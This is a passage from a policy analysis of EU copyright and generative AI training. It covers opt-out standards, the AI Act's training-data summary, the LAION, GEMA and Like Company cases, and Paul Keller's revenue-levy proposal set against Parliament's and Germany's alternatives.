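None of this has yet produced a generally accepted system. In *Key Issues* (2026), a list dated 19 October and prepared for a Commission consultation, Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs, much as Keller did. The list gives no compliance figures, so it records a leading open-licensing organisation's opinion of developers' conduct rather than measuring it.

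### The training-data summary

Rightholders can hardly enforce an opt-out without knowing what a developer copied. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act therefore requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. In June 2024, Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation published a blueprint for this summary, with Warso as lead author and Keller as a co-author. They wanted the summary to serve rightholders and everyone else with a legitimate interest in the data, including people concerned about privacy or discrimination.

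The Commission's template of July 2025 requires providers to describe their main types of data and name large public datasets. For material scraped from the web, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, while smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. These lists may include a newspaper's large website but probably not a photographer's small one. The template does not require providers to list individual works.

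The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a provider to correct its conduct, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Under the Act's recitals, the AI Office, the Commission department responsible, should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance. The Commission can act against a provider that publishes no summary or has no opt-out policy, but a photographer who wants compensation for one picture still has to go to a national court.

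### Three court cases

The first important case was in Germany. LAION, a Hamburg non-profit, had compiled a dataset of almost six billion links to images with descriptions, which developers used to train image generators. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check it against its description. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under Germany's version of Article 3. The higher court in Hamburg upheld the dismissal in December 2025 and also accepted a defence under Article 4.

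The picture came from a stock agency whose terms, written in ordinary prose, prohibited automated downloading. The directive's recitals mention terms and conditions as a possible machine-readable opt-out, whereas Keller's 2024 brief excluded such statements unless they were explicitly machine-readable. The higher court found no effective opt-out, given the technology available in 2021, when LAION made the copy. A court could rule differently on later copies, since software now reads prose far better. The case supports Keller's view of dataset building, but the courts did not have to rule on training itself because LAION's download came before training.

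The ruling in *GEMA v OpenAI* contradicted Keller's position on a central point. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, sued over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover those copies. Keller had published his Article 3 argument two weeks earlier, and it depends on a released model containing none of the works. If other courts follow Munich, a public library would have to prevent memorisation or remove memorised works before releasing its model, or obtain permission for those works. The ruling does not undermine his view of the earlier stages, because the court distinguished copying for analysis from lasting copies in the model. It is a first-instance judgment and does not bind courts in other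 countries.

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, complains that Google used its articles in training the Gemini models and in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). An Advocate General proposes a solution, which the judges can reject.

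Szpunar thinks the Court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He addressed them anyway and concluded that the mining exception generally permits training and that the three-step test does not change this. His opinion is the strongest support so far for Keller's reading, and he rejects the main objection to it. But he called some of his views on these hypothetical questions provisional, and if the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they will not decide the training question.

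He wants the Court to decide the part about articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering a user. In 2023, Keller and Warso had set aside the use of works as input to a finished model as a separate legal question. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, publishers have no monopoly on the facts in their articles. But a chatbot may infringe their rights if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer reproduces an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective countermeasures.

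Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* (2026) reported the opinion as a defeat for Google. That is fair regarding the chatbot's answers, but Szpunar's view on training favours developers. The judges began deliberating on the day of the opinion, and a judgment usually takes several months.

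## The proposal for a levy on AI companies

While defending the mining exceptions as a legal basis for AI training, Keller also argued that AI companies should pay for what they take from the web. Since 2023 he has wanted them to pay through a levy, a compulsory payment into a common fund. His plan has changed a good deal since then. In November 2026 he gave up the individual opt-out, which he had spent three years trying to make workable.

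### From the digital commons to Public AI

Keller's argument in *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright*, a June 2023 Open Future essay, rests on the scale of AI training. He held that a generative model's output is neither a copy nor an adaptation of the works in its training data, so copyright applies only to the temporary copies that developers make during training. Developers train image generators on billions of works, and removing one makes no noticeable difference to the model, so a single illustrator has almost no bargaining power. Keller concluded that companies were appropriating all the knowledge that software can collect from the web, much of which is in the public domain, openly licensed, or the work of online communities in which copyright hardly matters.

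He proposed that creators who objected to training should have a guaranteed opt-out, which would also enable them to sell licences. Everything else would stay available for training, and any company that commercially deployed a generative system trained on large amounts of public content would pay a levy. The money would support the digital commons or some other cause that benefits humanity, such as a global fund for climate adaptation. Keller did not want to distribute it through copyright licensing, because professional creators in collective management organisations would then receive money that a much larger group had helped to earn. He doubted that national laws could deal with the problem and suggested a "new social contract" such as the Global Digital Compact, which the United Nations planned to agree in 2024. The essay does not specify the levy's rate or who would collect it.

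Keller was still defending the opt-out in February 2025. In his reply to the British government, *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (Keller, 2025), he called the EU's approach "a sensible balance".

Four months later, *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), an Open Future white paper, described two risks: a few companies could gain control over how people find and use knowledge, and the institutions and markets that support the people who produce it could decline. A levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information would help with the second risk. This time creators and rightholders were among the proposed recipients, along with public service media, heritage institutions and open content platforms. The levy does little about the first risk, since a company that pays it keeps its position in the market. To address that risk,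 Keller proposed Public AI, meaning publicly funded models, data and computing governed in the public interest, and he wanted part of the levy to fund it.

Less than two weeks after the white paper appeared, Axel Voss, the German conservative who had steered the copyright directive through Parliament, published a draft report on generative AI. He suggested an interim flat fee of 5–7% of AI companies' global revenue. In Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025), Keller agreed with Voss that unpaid training threatened the economic basis of cultural production, but objected that the draft did not settle whose revenue would count, or from which activities. He conceded that his own proposal still lacked a rate and a way to distribute the money.

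### Three conditions for any levy

In 2026 Keller set out what a levy would have to achieve, in *Who pays for the commons*, an essay for the website Bot Populi. He wanted the obligation to arise when a company puts an AI service on the market. During training nobody yet knows what a model will earn, and tracing its value back to particular works is technically difficult. Once the service is on sale, the revenue is there to measure. He then named three conditions:

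1. The money must reach beyond copyright holders. Models have also learned from public-domain works, open research, library collections and things that ordinary people share without expecting payment. Collective management organisations exist to pay professional rightholders, so a levy that used only them would miss most contributors. Keller also wanted policymakers to consider what share should leave the country or region that collects it, because rightholders in the Global North dominate the debate.
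2. Part of the money must go to Public AI. Otherwise the levy might slow the decline of existing institutions while a few companies became the gatekeepers of knowledge. Keller compared this with the early internet, when governments failed to build public alternatives to commercial platforms. He accepted that a levy could cover only some of the cost.
3. Research and the development of open-source models must be exempt, since Public AI depends on both.

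Keller called these political tests. He wrote that a mechanism that failed any of them would either entrench existing inequalities or leave the problem unsolved. He added that copyright licensing might work better than a levy in some sectors, such as music and audiovisual production.

The 2023 essay, the comments on Voss's draft and the *Bot Populi* essay present concentrated economic and political power as the danger. They do not discuss catastrophic AI risk or loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems.

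### The mechanism of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Keller presented a much more detailed plan in Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper for the Commission's copyright consultation. The Commission had said that it wanted to improve creators' pay and also give AI developers easier access to protected content. Keller pointed out that a measure for one aim usually harms the other. Stricter opt-outs leave developers with less data, while broader exceptions leave rightholders without payment. He proposed an exchange in which developers get the data and rightholders collectively get a share of the revenue:

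1. The obligation arises when a company commercially supplies access, on the EU market, to a model trained on publicly available content. It does not matter where the company is based or where it trained the model.
2. The company pays a percentage of its EU revenue from supplying that access.
3. The payment goes into a single EU-level fund.
4. The larger part of the fund goes to creators and rightholders through collective management organisations, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A "significant, fixed share" goes to those who look after publicly available content, namely heritage institutions, open knowledge projects and public service media.
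5. Research is exempt, and so are the development and release of open-source models. If somebody sells access to an open-source model, the obligation applies.
6. Content behind a paywall or another access control stays outside the scheme, and its owner can still license it. The plan also leaves alone the use of works by a finished model, for example when a chatbot retrieves a news article to answer a question.

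In return, rightholders could no longer opt their publicly available content out of AI training. They would instead have a legal claim to payment, which they could not sign away and could exercise only through a collective management organisation. The requirement to use such an organisation resembles the exclusive assignment to Buma/Stemra that Keller had tried to loosen in the Dutch pilot, but it would cover only the claim to payment, not the works themselves.

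The figures in this example are invented because Open Future does not specify the shares. Suppose a company earns €1 billion a year from selling access to its model, including €400 million in the EU.

1. At a rate of 5%, the company pays €20 million into the fund. (Voss's fee of 5–7% of global revenue would have cost it €50–70 million.)
2. Collective management organisations receive 70% of this, or €14 million. If half of that is reserved for authors and performers, they get at least €7 million.
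3. The other 30%, or €6 million, goes to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.
4. A university trains a model on the same web pages and releases it under an open-source licence. It pays nothing. A hosting company then sells access to the university's model and earns €10 million from it in the EU, so the hosting company pays €500,000.
5. A newspaper keeps its archive behind a paywall. The company needs a separate licence to train on the archive, and whatever it pays for that goes to the newspaper and not to the fund.

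Keller also did not settle which models count as open, or how to measure "deemed model access". This term presumably refers to a company's use of its own model inside another product, such as a search engine, when nobody pays separately for the model. The method of measurement could matter more than the levy's percentage, because a company that bundles its model with other services might otherwise report very little revenue from it.

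Open Future developed the proposal in consultation with stakeholders including Mistral, a French developer of language models, and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators. It says that it alone is responsible for the content. Mistral had itself called for a European content levy earlier in the year. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, because a levy would replace the risk of lawsuits and opt-outs with a predictable cost, and their American competitors would have to pay on the same terms. Open Future's announcement does not name any rightholder organisation that it consulted.

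### How the mechanism compares with Keller's conditions

The plan meets the third condition, at least in principle, because it exempts research and open-source development. How well the exemption protects them depends on the definition of an open model, which has not yet been set.

The proposal partly meets the first condition. Libraries, Wikipedia and public broadcasters could receive money without proving that they own any rights. But most of the fund would go through the collective management organisations that Keller had wanted to avoid in 2023, and the announcement mentions no share for countries outside the EU. It also doesn't set out a separate arrangement for music or film, where he had thought licensing might work better.

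The proposal appears not to meet the second condition, because Open Future describes two destinations for the money and neither is Public AI. Keller had asked for such funding in the white paper and again in March 2026, and then made it a condition of any levy in the *Bot Populi* essay. Public developers would still benefit from the exemption and from clearer rules on training data, and a national library could perhaps spend its share on a model. But none of this guarantees them any income, and computing is expensive. The legal form may explain the omission, though Open Future does not say so. A claim to remuneration under copyright law compensates people for the use of existing material, so it is an awkward basis for financing new models. By the standard of Keller's essay, the plan would spread the money more fairly but leave control over AI largely unchanged.

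### Parliament's preference for licensing

On 10 March 2026, Parliament adopted a revised version of Voss's report by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (Lacourt, 2026). The resolution does not oblige the Commission to propose anything. Its text, *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), shows that most members wanted a market in licences. They asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective agreements in each sector and opposed any framework that would give AI providers a global licence for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Instead, they wanted rightholders and providers to negotiate a price that reflects the value of the content.

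Keller replied the same day in Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026). He argued that rightholders can already negotiate collectively with AI developers under current law, so a missing legal instrument cannot explain the lack of large-scale agreements. In his view, developers have little reason to pay while training on public content carries little legal risk, and the deals that do happen favour the largest and best-organised rightholders. In November he added that these deals also favour the largest AI developers, and that even a well-functioning market could not cover most of the content used to train models.

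Parliament partly answered the first argument by asking for a rebuttable presumption, under which a provider that is not open about its training data would have to prove that it had not used a protected work. A provider that lost such a case would also pay the rightholder's reasonable legal costs. The added legal risk would give developers a reason to negotiate, and Keller acknowledged that greater transparency could have this effect. His argument about reach is harder to answer, because a presumption that helps a publisher with lawyers does not help the author of an old forum post or bring in any money for a public-domain collection.

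Keller also thought that a levy would remove the need for itemised lists of training data, because a company would owe the money whichever works it had used. This is true for collecting the money, but collective management organisations would still need some basis for dividing their share among millions of works.

Keller and Communia's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* both read the resolution as reluctantly accepting that the mining exceptions cover AI training. The resolution itself is less definite, noting "ambiguities" in how the directive applies to generative AI and asking for a swift clarification.

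### The power to refuse

The cultural sector wants a say over training as well as payment. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI and copyright*, reported that the sector welcomed Parliament's resolution because it called for both authorisation and remuneration. Parliament insisted that developers must respect a refusal and that rightholders must stay free to decide whether to license their works to AI systems and at what price. Keller's plan conflicts with these demands for everything on the open web. A percentage of revenue may not strictly be a "flat-rate payment", but the law would still give the permission and set the price. An illustrator who objects to generative AI on principle would receive money for a use she wanted to prevent. In 2023 Keller cited such objections as a reason for guaranteeing the opt-out.

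He replies that rightholders keep control by restricting access. They can put a work behind a paywall or a login to keep it out of training or to sell a licence for it.

Access control suits subscription newspapers and academic publishers, which already restrict access, but it works much less well for people who depend on being seen. A photographer who hides her portfolio also hides it from clients, and a news site funded by advertising loses its readers. Like a website-based opt-out, access control does nothing about copies on other people's sites. Work-based opt-outs might have covered those copies, but the plan would end them for training on public content.

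However, the opt-out that rightholders would give up is worth less in practice than in theory. Many have never used it, and even a successful opt-out brings in no money unless a developer then buys a licence. A study published by the European Parliament (2025) reached a conclusion fairly close to Keller's on economic grounds. It favoured a compulsory licence with a royalty set by a regulator, and ranked exceptions with opt-outs but no payment as the worst option. According to the study, opt-outs shrink the supply of existing data, and without payment nothing funds new work. This supports compulsory payment in general, though not every feature of Keller's fund. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a creator's refusal deserves protection even when payment would leave most creators better off.

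### Rival proposals in late 2026

The German government made a competing proposal in its submission to the Commission's consultation, which the news agency dpa reported on 27 November. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had outlined the idea on 9 November. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that AI providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU, such as texts, music or videos that compete with human work. They would have to pay even if no particular work was recognisable in the output. This avoids a difficulty in current lawsuits, where claimants have to show that a developer used their work and can usually do so only if the model reproduces it. EU law would also apply regardless of where the company had trained the model.

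Keller's plan shares these two advantages but differs from the German plan mainly on the opt-out and the basis for payment. The German government had not published its paper by 28 November, but *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that rightholders who allow training would receive royalties through collective management organisations, while those who opt out could negotiate their own licences. If that account is right, the German plan would let rightholders keep the power to refuse training, which Keller would largely abolish. Keller's levy is also easier to calculate because it is a percentage of revenue from model access, whereas the German plan would need a test for when an output competes with human work.

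Germany was also gathering support from other governments. On 17 November, it and ten other states urged the Commission to propose new copyright legislation (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). By the culture ministers' meeting later that week, the group had grown to fifteen, including France, Poland and Spain (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026). On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen states, again on Germany's initiative, had called for a revision of EU copyright rules to make AI companies pay creators. This call may be a separate text, which would explain the lower number. States that want AI companies to pay do not necessarily support Keller's fund, since licences or the German model could serve the same aim.

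A French bill by Senator Laure Darcos would shift the burden of proof and leave the parties to negotiate. If there were plausible signs that an AI provider had used a protected work, a civil court would presume that it had, unless the provider proved otherwise. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April, and it was on the National Assembly's agenda for 19 November, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), an AI-written summary of reporting by the news site Next. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, opposed the bill and said he would prefer a tax.

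In the *Bot Populi* essay, Keller cited a similar idea from an Indian government working paper of December 2025, which proposes a compulsory payment linked to AI companies' revenue. He criticised the proposal for paying only registered rightholders. He also cited CREATe's proposal, in its response to the British consultation, to broadly allow training before a product is commercial and impose obligations once it reaches the market. He adopted the same division between development and sale in his own plan.

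The Commission's position has so far been closer to Parliament's than to Keller's. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission promised to explore measures that make licences easier to conclude and did not mention a levy. It is also examining the mining exceptions as part of its review of the copyright directive. Mills expects draft legislation in the first half of 2027.
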